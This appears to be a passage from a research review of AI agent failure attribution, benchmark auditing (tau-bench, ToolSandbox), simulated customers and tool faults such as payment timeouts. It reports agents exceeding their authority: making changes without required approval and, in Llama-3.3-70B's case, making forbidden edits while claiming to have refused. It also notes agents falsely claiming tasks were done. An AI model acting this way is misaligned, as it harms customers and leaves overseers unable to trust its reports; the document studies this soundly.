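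AgentTrace's advantage comes mostly from using each step's position in the run. With only its position features, it still scored 87.3%. The test's designer had planted 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3, so a program that always chose whichever of those two steps had more bugs would be right at least 30% of the time without reading anything. That 30% is twice the best step accuracy on Who&When. Real failures often begin early, but a method trained to favor early steps will miss late errors, including a mistake in the write call itself.

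In *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They can Learn From Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce AgentErrorBench, a set of labelled failures from simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and GAIA. They sort errors by the part of the agent that produced them, such as memory, planning or action. Their program AgentDebug finds the root cause of a failure and gives the agent corrective feedback. It beat the strongest alternative by 24% on all-correct accuracy, their strictest measure of diagnosis.

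Finding the error while the run is still in progress is even harder. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of a run and asked whether the run was already past recovery. The model caught 18.2% of such cases when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Its median lead time was zero. When the error was an ignored requirement, adding the requirements raised the share it caught from 3% to 22%.

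### Repairing a run from the suspected origin

*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) uses the diagnosis to repair the run. It finds the earliest step of the plan that the results contradict, keeps everything before that step and has the agent redo the rest. It accepts the new version only if that version scores better than the old one.

They tested it in two ways. In one, the agent judged for itself which requirements it had missed. In the other, the benchmark's scoring program told it, without saying how to meet them. With Claude Opus 4.6:

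| Tasks | Single attempt | PIVOT, judging itself | PIVOT, told what it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86.0 | 89.3 | 96.2 |
| Shopping | 50.8 | 55.8 | 98.3 |
| GAIA | 57.0 | 64.8 | 71.5 |

On the shopping tasks, the agent could fix nearly all its mistakes once it knew what they were, but it seldom found them on its own. The third column is an upper limit because no live service supplies a list of violated requirements.

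Zhang, Popa and colleagues report that GAIA failures typically came from information the agent never retrieved, and less often from information it misused. Yet contradicting evidence was present in 72% of the 95 runs, many of which were GAIA questions. Both findings can be true because evidence that an answer is unsupported may not include the right answer. An agent that heeded a note that the distances are simulated would avoid giving a false answer, but it would still lack the real distances. An agent about to make a mistaken cancellation, however, would only need to stop to prevent the harm.

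### Testing a cause by replaying the run

An early error doesn't necessarily cause the failure that follows it. A hard task makes an agent more likely to make a mistake early and also more likely to fail later for an unrelated reason. In an example cited by Zhao and colleagues, Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 9,374 coding runs and found that the familiar link between long runs and failure reversed once they accounted for task difficulty.

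A replay tests the cause directly. The researcher restores the run to step t, corrects that step and lets the agent continue by itself. The effect of the step is

P(success | same history, step t corrected) − P(success | same history, step t unchanged)

Estimating the success rates of corrected and unchanged runs requires many continuations of each, because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time. If 15 of 20 corrected runs succeed and 5 of 20 unchanged runs do, the estimated effect is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 27 points.

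Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, shows why the unchanged runs are essential. He ran nine models on 20 simulated business tasks, 2,128 runs in all, and compared the database before and after each run to detect damage. No combination of model and task caused damage every time. Claude Opus 4.6 made a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 attempts. If an analyst reworded an early message in one of those five runs and started again, the new run would have about an 84% chance of being harmless even if the rewording had no effect.

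Replay also differs from the method of Zhang, Yin and colleagues, whose annotators assumed that every later step would be correct. In a replay, the agent may make a second mistake. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of their 95 runs, and correcting only the first might not have saved any of those 34. For the renamed account, a researcher could undo the renaming in one set of replays, correct the message's recipient in another and do both in a third. If the agent still waited for Alex when only the renaming was undone, the renaming would be a separate fault and not the cause of the delay.

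The correction has to leave the rest of the task to the agent. If the researcher replaces Dana's skipped check with "this is a Saver ticket, so refuse", the agent has the answer to the whole task, and almost any run would improve. Making the missing read call and returning its normal result is a fairer test, because the agent still has to apply the rule.

None of the large annotation studies re-ran its failures in this way. PIVOT comes closest, but its agent gets a diagnosis and another attempt together. In most settings, it beat a method that also makes several attempts but without outside help, which suggests that the diagnosis contributes something. *ProbeAgent* (2026) uses explanations of past failures to design new executable tests, so an explanation has to predict failures as well as account for them.

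For service agents, replay needs a sandbox that can restore the database, the simulated customer and the agent's context to the same moment.

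## Audits of ToolSandbox and tau-bench

A replay can test a suspected cause of failure only if the new run is scored correctly. In a sandbox, a program does the scoring, and most published success rates for tool-using agents also depend on such programs. They can pass a run in which the agent did the task badly or not at all, and fail one in which it did everything right. Audits of τ-bench have found both kinds of error.

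### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and tried deliberately useless agents on them. On τ-bench, an agent that immediately ended every conversation passed 38% of airline tasks and 6.0% of retail tasks. A real agent based on GPT-4o solved 35% of the airline tasks.

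The do-nothing agent passes because some simulated customers ask for things that the policy forbids. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the task doesn't require the agent's messages to include any particular information, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Dana's request is the same kind of task, so an agent that ignored her would get the same score as one that checked her fare, explained the rule and offered to change the date.

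A second useless agent output all the data it had and scored slightly higher than the silent one, with 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail. A few tasks require a short piece of text such as "4", and the program accepts it anywhere in the agent's messages. In a live service, this agent would have shown one customer everybody else's bookings.

Searching for text has another weakness, because a search for "€240" matches both "the total is €240" and "the total is not €240". Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found a similar gap in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. One task requires the agent to tell managers what their equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that left out the answer about the budget or reversed it, and the scoring program gave these replies full marks as long as they included the totals.

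pass^k doesn't expose the do-nothing agent either. It behaves identically every time, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks for any k, while a real agent's score usually falls as k rises.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%. That is right for an agent whose true success rate is zero, but it doesn't mean that every agent's score is 38 points too high. A real agent talks to the customer and can make write calls, so it can fail a refusal task by granting the request. A benchmark without such tasks would favour agents that grant every request.

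An agent can pass 19 of the 50 airline tasks by doing nothing, so the overall score can overstate its ability. An agent that scores 60% could have passed all 19 but only 11 (35%) of the other 31. Separate scores for the two groups would show this. A ToolSandbox-style milestone for reading the fare rules would also keep an agent that does nothing from getting full credit.

### Failures that were the benchmark's fault

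Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked for the opposite mistake, failures that weren't the agent's fault. They used runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the original 50 airline tasks. They started with tasks that almost no run passed and tasks that stronger models failed relatively often, since both patterns suggest a faulty task.

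Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged failed runs with the policy and the answer key in front of them. The rubric told them to blame the benchmark only if all of these held:

- the agent had complied with the written policy;
- it had reasonably followed the customer's instructions;
- a fault in the task or its answer key was the best explanation for the failure.

People then checked every task by hand and found 25 of the 50 to be flawed.

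| Flaw | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key expects the agent to cancel a basic economy ticket that meets no condition for cancelling |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The instructions don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database or the grading is wrong | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

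The conflicts with policy are the most worrying for an airline. In the basic economy example, an agent fails the task if it correctly refuses to cancel, and can pass if it cancels. Tuning an agent to do better on that task would teach it to make Dana's mistake.

Removing the 25 flawed tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since the flawed tasks were half of the 50, the average on them must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%, which means the models almost never passed a flawed task five times in a row.

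Some of that rise could come from starting the search with tasks that nearly every agent fails, since dropping such tasks raises the average on any benchmark, even if they are merely hard. Kirgis and colleagues name a specific defect in each task, so much of the rise is probably real. But 40.0% is a score on a smaller and possibly easier test, and the agents might have scored differently on repaired versions of the 25 dropped tasks.

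The audit also could not reveal undeserved passes, because under the rubric, judges were to stop if a run had passed. Finding them requires reading the runs that the program rewarded.

### How far the judges agreed

After finishing their review, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that Cuadron and colleagues had already reviewed the same tasks. This made it possible to compare the two human teams with each other, as well as people with models.

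| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Of these, also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | Agreement on all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and colleagues | 24 | 20 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 80% |

Kirgis and colleagues flagged exactly half the tasks, so 72% agreement is modest when a reviewer who flagged tasks at random would agree with them about 50% of the time. The models missed few flaws, but GPT-5 blamed the benchmark for 12 of the 25 tasks that the human reviewers considered sound, and Claude did so for nine. A team that relied on these models alone would attribute many of an agent's real mistakes to the benchmark.

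The agreement between the two human teams is better evidence than the agreement between Kirgis and colleagues and the models, because Kirgis and colleagues had the models' verdicts before they made their own. But the two teams disagreed about nine tasks, and only 21 of the 50 tasks passed both reviews without a flag.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 failed runs from five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software. They judged that 15.3% of the runs had been wrongly scored as failures. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. The rate ranged from none of 24 runs on WorkArena to 21.7% on WebArena and AssistantBench. These are shares of failed runs, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of flawed tasks in τ-bench.

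### Removing tasks or repairing them

The maintainers of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard now warn on the page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 tasks have known issues, and they offer the other 26 as a cleaner test. Cuadron and colleagues repaired tasks instead, producing a revised set called τ-bench Verified. Sierra made its own corrections in the March 2026 release.

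Agents can sometimes pass flawed tasks. The top entry on *TAU-bench Airline*, the leaderboard's page for the original tasks, is o4-mini from April 2025, which scored 56% in a single run. That is 28 tasks, two more than the 26 without known issues, so the agent must have passed at least two faulty ones. It may have been lucky with the customer's wording, or its actions may have matched a faulty answer key.

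Removing tasks is quick and needs no new answer keys, but a test with only 26 tasks is imprecise: a 60% pass rate has a margin of error of roughly 19 percentage points. Repairing tasks keeps the test at full size but can miss flaws or introduce new ones. A τ-bench score means little without the version, because the choice of tasks alone nearly doubled the average score in the log analysis.

### What the final database leaves out

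Even if every answer key were correct, τ-bench would miss mistakes that do not affect the final database. ToolSandbox can catch some of them because it scores every turn of the run.

| What the agent does | Final-state check | Milestones and minefields |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the delivery address on the wrong order, notices and restores it | pass | zero, if the author made the first change a minefield |
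| Opens another customer's reservation for no reason | pass | zero, if the author made that read call a minefield |
| Cancels a refundable ticket without checking the fare | pass | lower score, if the fare check is a milestone |

In a live shop, the parcel might ship while the wrong address is in place. The sandbox doesn't simulate shipping, so an address that the agent changed and then restored looks the same as one it never changed.

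ToolSandbox can catch all three problems, but only if the scenario's author anticipated them. Some of the doubts about τ-bench's scores also apply to ToolSandbox's. An agent that does nothing never sets off a minefield, so whether it earns credit on an impossible task depends on what else the author requires. ToolSandbox also accepts a text message with roughly the right wording. If it measures similarity by shared words, "I am coming tonight" would score well when the user wanted to say "I am not coming tonight". Running the two useless agents through all 1,032 scenarios would be an easy first audit.

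The one real strength of τ-bench's final-state check is that it compares the whole database. A narrower check can miss damage, as Khurdi found in one of his simulated business tasks, where the agent must stop and wait for an advisory board to approve a change. The benchmark's own scoring program checked only whether an incident had been reopened and whether the change was still at the right stage. On the three models he had held back for the final test, Khurdi counted 20 runs with damage. The program passed 18 of them because the agents had edited fields it did not check, such as the plan or the closing notes. An unauthorised edit to a plan is less serious than a deleted record, but a check of the full database would have caught it.

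Reading the agent's messages is not enough to tell whether it made a forbidden change. Llama-3.3-70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs on that task while declaring that it had refused, so a judge who saw only the declarations would have counted those 12 runs as safe refusals.

Two agents with the same score can also fail in very different ways. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 sound airline tasks in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, which an airline would consider much worse than being unhelpful.

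### Why one run per task misses occasional harm

Khurdi mainly tested whether an agent that does damage on a task does it every time. He ran each model 16 times on six tasks and 8 times on the other fourteen, with 32 runs of the approval task for three of the models. He reset the database before each run. He counted damage only when the agent made an irreversible change outside its authority, including a change made without a required approval. He counted a wrong but authorised result as an ordinary task failure.

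| Model | Runs with damage on the approval task |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 of 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 of 32 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 of 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 |

In Khurdi's development set, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these combinations produced no damage 80% of the time. For the held-out models the figure was 57.5%, but it is based on only five combinations, fewer than the eight he had required in advance, and he doesn't treat it as confirmation.

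An airline can't use these rates to predict how often its own agent will do harm, because Khurdi wrote the tasks so that damage would be frequent but not certain. That design also makes it less surprising that no combination failed every time. The calculation of missed harm applies much more widely than the rates do.

Suppose an agent wrongly cancels 2% of the Saver tickets that customers ask it to cancel. One test run misses the problem 98% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all come out clean is

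0.98ⁿ

which is 85% for 8 runs and 36% for 50. It takes 149 runs to bring it below 5%. Looked at from the other side, 50 clean runs are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, or about 60 wrongful cancellations in every 1,000 requests.

Testing 50 different tasks once each gives the same 36% chance of seeing no damage if every task carries a 2% risk. Single runs are much less reliable when the risk is concentrated in one task. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one of Khurdi's 20 tasks, in about 16% of runs, so running all 20 once would miss it 84% of the time. About 18 runs of that one task would reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. A team with a fixed number of test runs should therefore use most of its repeats on tasks where a wrong write call is hard to undo.

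Running a test more times helps only if its check can detect the harm. For example, if the test uses a flexible ticket, even 50 runs won't reveal that the agent skipped the fare check.

Khurdi concludes that testing before release cannot certify an agent and that safeguards must act on every run, at the moment of the write call. The case for such safeguards is strong, but "cannot certify" is an overstatement for common errors. Eighteen runs are practical and would probably have exposed the problem in Opus 4.6. Testing becomes impractical for rare errors, because ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 error-free runs.

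### What scores near the ceiling mean

A community list on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, ranks Claude Mythos Preview first among 38 models on τ²-bench in April 2026, with a score of 89.2%. The entry does not give the task version or the number of attempts, so the score is only a rough guide. AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an undated Stanford page of recorded results, marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

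If 89.2% is the success rate for single attempts, the agent fails about one attempt in nine. Its pass^4 could be anywhere from 63%, if all tasks are equally hard, to 89%, if it always fails the same ones. An airline would need to know which is closer, because it can route requests to staff in advance only if it can predict which ones the agent will fail.

Faulty tasks also matter more as scores rise. In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, six have answer keys that fail any agent that follows the policy. An agent that scores 60% has 40 failures, and the faulty keys explain at most six of them, or 15%. An agent that scores 89% has only 11 failures, and the faulty keys could explain six, so more than half of its failures might be correct behaviour. An agent that always followed the policy could not score above 94% on this test, so a higher score would be a reason to check whether the agent's cancellations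 broke the policy.

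## Simulated users and tools compared with real ones

After a benchmark's answer keys are repaired, its customers and tools are still simulated. Even a perfect score on a fully repaired τ-bench wouldn't show how the agent handles people who leave out information, or a payment service that stops responding halfway through a refund.

### The same agent with people and with simulators

The cleanest way to test a user simulator is to replace it with people while keeping the agent and the tasks the same. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did this with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Each participant read a customer's instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2 and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, for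 a total of 495 conversations. The same agent also did the tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest rate would expect the agent to fail in 22.2% of conversations rather than 36.4%, or about 39% fewer failures than real customers would see.

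By contrast, the agent did worse with four simulators trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex role-play instructions. One simulator sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent, so a simulator that makes the agent fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic.

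### How simulated customers behave

GPT-4o, which many τ-bench experiments have used as the customer, differs from people in ways that are easy to count:

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

To turn such counts into a score, Zhou, Sun and colleagues compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

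similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A score of 100 means that the simulator's value on a measure equals that of real users. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short turns. The team averages these scores within four areas of behaviour, then combines them with measures of task outcomes and survey answers into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index. Different groups of people, compared with each other, scored 92.7.

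A simulator can score well on one part of the index and poorly on another. One part sorts the tasks by difficulty and measures how far the agent's success rate with a simulator departs from its rate with people. GPT-4o had the smallest average gap, 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. On these tasks, it was therefore nearly as good a guide to success rates as another group of people, but it didn't sound much like a customer, scoring only 31.5 out of 100 for communication style.

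A simulated user can produce a realistic success rate but unrealistic errors. In one retail task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, got an authentication error, tried again with a user ID and finished in eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, wrote in full sentences and finished in three. Each extra turn gives the agent another chance to guess at something the customer hasn't said, and a simulator that provides all the information at the start removes most of those chances.

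In an airline task, the agent found that a booking wasn't the New York to Chicago trip the customer had in mind. The human customer rejected the agent's proposals with "No" and "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and in the same message told the agent to add three bags to the mismatched booking. The task may have called for those bags, so GPT-4o may not have made a mistake, but the exchange shows how much can depend on the customer, who is often the last check before a write call. When Omar's agent is about to cancel the Oslo flight, for example, a blunt "I only asked for the price" would stop it.

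It is still unclear how often real customers catch such errors. Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted frustrated or accusing words across all turns, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. Real people may also miss errors that a simulator would catch, because the simulator has the full instructions at every turn.

### What people count as success

The survey asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. They said it had in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench scored as failures, and that it had not, or had only partly, in 33% of the runs that τ-bench scored as successes. By these percentages, participants and the scoring program disagreed about roughly 230 of the 495 conversations, or nearly half.

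Some of the disagreement must come from faulty tasks, but a customer can also be wrong about whether a run succeeded. Dana would have called hers a complete success, since she got her refund and couldn't have known that it broke the fare rules. Agents also often claim to have finished a task when they haven't, and a participant who believed such a claim would have rated the run a success. Conversely, some of the 33% may be correct refusals, because a customer who is refused may not regard her task as complete.

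The paper calls the τ-bench score "orthogonal" to people's judgments, which is a little too strong, since the association was 0.168 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1. An airline needs both measurements because it can check the database to see whether the agent followed the rules, but it has to ask the customer whether the agent dealt with the right problem.

Replacing the human survey with a language model doesn't solve this. GPT-5.1 overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%, but rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

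### Limits of the human study, and a failed fix

The participants were playing a role. Someone who reads "you want to return an air purifier" has no money at stake and may give up sooner, or stay calmer, than someone with a broken appliance. All of the participants lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. They all talked to the same agent. The ranking of five simulators was largely the same with a second agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no people took part in that test.

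The flawed τ-bench tasks affect the absolute success rates. They matter less for the comparison, since people and simulators faced the same ones.

Quality control may also have made the human customers seem more orderly than they were. GPT-5 judged whether each participant had played the role properly, and the team kept only the conversations that passed. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered good. If it tended to reject curt or confused customers, the true gap between people and simulators is wider than the published one.

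One possible remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Customer's words that fall in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
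| Uncertain turns | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotional turns | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Overall index | not applicable | 70.9 | 64.6 |
| Gap in the agent's success rate | not applicable | 18 points | 29 points |

The new prompt improved the first two measures, but the simulator became too uncertain and, despite its instructions, less emotional. The gap in success rates, which matters most to a developer, grew by 11 points. This suggests that developers who adjust a simulator's manners should compare success rates with simulated users and real people again afterwards, though testing one prompt on 50 tasks doesn't rule out a better one.

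To make testing cheaper than running every task with people, the study recommends that developers use simulators for broad comparisons between agents. People should then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the same agent still performs best.

### Different customers get different results

An average over all customers can hide a group that the agent serves badly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to work through τ-bench retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five simulated runs had succeeded.

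The simulated success rate on these tasks averages 50% by design. The rate with the American participants was close, at 45.2%, but the simulation greatly underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had failed in every simulated run, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

The first of these errors results partly from how the team selected the tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row in about a third of cases, so some of the "0%" tasks were not impossible. Selection can't easily explain the second error. The agent's average over all 115 retail tasks was about 68%, so a second round of simulated runs on the 60% tasks would be more likely to average above 60% than below it.

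The differences between groups of Americans were larger than the overall gap:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The researchers recruited White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so they can't tell which features of people's messages lowered the success rate. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

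Testing with a simulator that writes like the first group would not show an airline what the second group experiences. Results also depend on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

The choice mattered even more in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 580 tasks with customers who are annoyed, anxious, disappointed or occasionally cheerful. Language models also play these customers, following instructions that combine one of 22 emotions with a level of politeness, urgency and trust. If the agent keeps asking unnecessary questions, the customer can leave, and the run fails.

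An agent based on GLM-5.3 had an average pass^3 of 66.5% when GLM-5.2 simulated the customer, but 31.7% when a Qwen3 model did. With the Qwen3 customer, it also narrowly lost first place to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One simulated customer may have ended conversations sooner than the other, or the GLM agent may have handled messages from its own model family better. Without human customers for comparison, we can't tell which score is closer to how the agent would perform with real people. For now, the benchmark is better evidence of how much the choice of simulator can affect scores than of how well agents deal with angry customers.

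### What a live service adds

The tools in a sandbox differ from live ones as much as the customers do. A sandboxed function normally runs at once, reports what it did and leaves everything else as it was. A live service does most of this most of the time. The invented airline could run into any of these exceptions:

| What happens | What the agent sees | A mistake that could follow |
|---|---|---|
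| The agent's login expires | "Not authorised" | It tells the customer that the airline forbids her request |
| The service limits calls per minute | "Too many requests" | It skips the fare check to save a call |
| The provider changes a field in the tool | An error, or nothing unusual | It enters the refund in the wrong currency |
| An update takes a minute to appear | The old status | It repeats a cancellation or refund that worked |
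| A staff member edits the booking | Nothing | It acts on details that are no longer true |
| A reply doesn't arrive in time | "Timed out" | It pays the customer again |

Expired logins and rate limits produce an error message, which gives the agent a reason to stop even if it misreads the message. An edit by someone else produces no such warning. Suppose Omar's agent reads his Rome booking at turn 3, and at turn 6 someone at the airport desk moves him to a later flight. At turn 8 the agent, still relying on the outdated details from turn 3, cancels the booking by its number, which is still valid, and gives up the seat Omar has just accepted.

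Database engineers have a standard defence against this. Each booking carries a version number that goes up with every edit, and a write call must include the version the caller read. If the agent sends version 4 when the booking is at version 5, the service rejects the call, and the agent must reread the booking. Testing in a sandbox that only one agent uses would never show whether this defence was missing.

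### A refund that times out

Timeouts are harder to handle because the error message doesn't say what happened. When the agent calls the refund tool:

1. the harness sends the request to the payment service;
2. the service pays the customer;
3. the service sends back a confirmation;
4. the harness passes the confirmation to the agent.

If the request is lost at step 1, the customer receives nothing, but if the confirmation is lost at step 3, she already has her money. In both cases, the harness reports a timeout to the agent.

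Suppose the airline makes 10,000 refunds and 2% of them time out, half before the payment and half after it. That leaves 200 customers about whom the agent knows nothing, of whom 100 have been paid. The result depends on what the agent does next, assuming that its second attempt works:

| Response to a timeout | Paid once | Paid twice | Not paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again without checking | 9,900 | 100 | 0 |
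| Give up | 9,900 | 0 | 100 |
| Look for the payment, and try again only if it is missing | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

With refunds of €240, retrying blindly costs the airline €24,000. Retries can also time out, so an agent that repeats the call until it gets a confirmation makes about 102 extra payments rather than 100. If the agent gives up instead, it tells 200 customers that their refund failed, which is false for half of them, and some of that half may ask again in a new conversation.

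Checking for an earlier payment before paying again works only if the payment record is up to date. If new payments take a minute to appear and the agent checks after five seconds, it finds no payment in any of the 200 cases and pays 100 customers twice, just as if it hadn't checked. Two ordinary features of live services, each fairly harmless alone, together cause these double payments even though the agent checks first.

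In a sandbox without timeouts, all three responses produce 10,000 correct refunds, so an airline would learn nothing about this error by testing its agent there, even over a million runs.

### Keys that make a retry safe

Payment services handle this with idempotency keys. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Before the first attempt, the program requesting the refund creates and saves a unique key, then sends it with the request. The service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again. If the first request never arrived, the service has no record of the key and pays the refund. The program can therefore retry safely without checking whether the first request arrived.

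The protection fails if the key changes between attempts, which can happen when a language model writes each retry afresh. If the key is one of the arguments the model fills in, it may generate a new one. Some systems calculate the key from the contents of the request, but then changing the note from "refund for cancelled flight" to "cancelled flight refund" produces a different key and a second payment. The model may also lose the record of the first attempt, for example if the harness has summarised the conversation since.

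A safer design has the harness, not the model, create and save the key. The developer still has to decide what counts as the same refund. If the key is just the reservation number, a later, legitimate refund of a baggage fee will look like a repeat, and the customer won't get it. If every tool call gets a new key, the key won't prevent duplicate refunds. Each key has to represent one decision to pay, so the airline needs a record of those decisions outside the conversation.

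Even a perfect key only prevents repetition. Dana's forbidden refund would still go through, but only once.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

Some benchmarks use fault injection, deliberately making a tool fail to see how the agent responds. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered 199 short tasks in 22 ways, each of which they traced to a bug report or a published study. They tested 21 models, mostly open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

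| What they changed | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typing errors and rewording | less than 5 points |
| Extra tools with the same name or a similar purpose | 10 to 20 points |
| Misleading information about a tool's cost or speed | about 40 points |
| An error message in reply to the first call | about 30 points |

The models coped well with untidy language but badly with untidy tools. When information was misleading, their usual mistake was choosing a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even when its description listed a higher cost. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Error messages lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 29.3 points and Qwen3-32B's by 37.7.

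The tests in the last row covered six kinds of error, including timeouts, rate limits, expired logins and changed parameters. The benchmark returned the error instead of the tool's result and scored the model's next move. A model got full marks for correctly repeating the call and zero for telling the user to try again later.

That scoring makes sense for a weather lookup, where repeating the call does no harm, but for a refund it rewards the response that pays 100 people twice. On a live service, a repeated call with an expired login would normally fail again, and asking for help could well be the right response.

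*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) used longer tasks, including booking flights and processing returns. When 15% to 20% of tool calls had faults, the success rate fell by 7.5% for a simple agent and by 10% for an agent that also wrote reflections on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler agents hold up better under stress. However, each agent faced only about 50 faults, so the difference in recovery could easily be due to chance, and the benchmark covers only 20 tasks and two older models.

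Here too, a timeout returns an error message without running the tool, so a retry can't cause a second payment. Even if it could, the scoring might not detect it. Gupta's example check for a travel task tests only whether the booking is confirmed and in the right passenger's name, so a run with a duplicate charge would still pass.

*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) contains 6,800 artificial tasks with similar faults, which the program again applies before the tool runs. The published results come from scripted programs, so they are more informative about the tasks than about language models. Adding a routine that repaired faulty calls raised the recovery rate after timeouts from 0% to about 50%, but the success rate on those tasks stayed at 50%, so a higher recovery rate does not necessarily mean that an agent completes more tasks. No program succeeded on the tasks with authorisation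 errors or rate limits, even with a larger allowance of tool calls.

All three benchmarks can show that an agent gives up too easily, but none tests whether it would repeat a payment that went through just before a timeout. Some faults in ReliabilityBench let the tool run and then alter its reply, but timeouts aren't among them. A small change would fix this. In half of the timeouts, the sandbox should carry out the call before it reports the error, and the scoring program should then count the payments.

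### Training on varied faults

Engineers who train robots in simulation have long varied the friction, weights and lighting at random, so that the real world looks like one more variation. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues applied this idea to tools by training a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples altered to include typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. They compared it with the same model trained on clean examples. They left runtime errors out of the training to test whether the benefit would carry over to them.

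It did, to some extent. Error messages had cost the original model 31.5 points of accuracy, and they cost the new one 23.1, a reduction of about 27%. The researchers attribute this to greater persistence, and the types of failure support them:

| Response to an error message | Trained on clean examples | Trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up without another call | 380 | 240 |
| Made a wrong call | 428 | 462 |
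| All failures | 808 | 702 |

The new model gave up 140 fewer times but made 34 more wrong calls. This tradeoff is good for read calls but may be bad for write calls, though giving up and making a wrong call count equally in the overall accuracy score.

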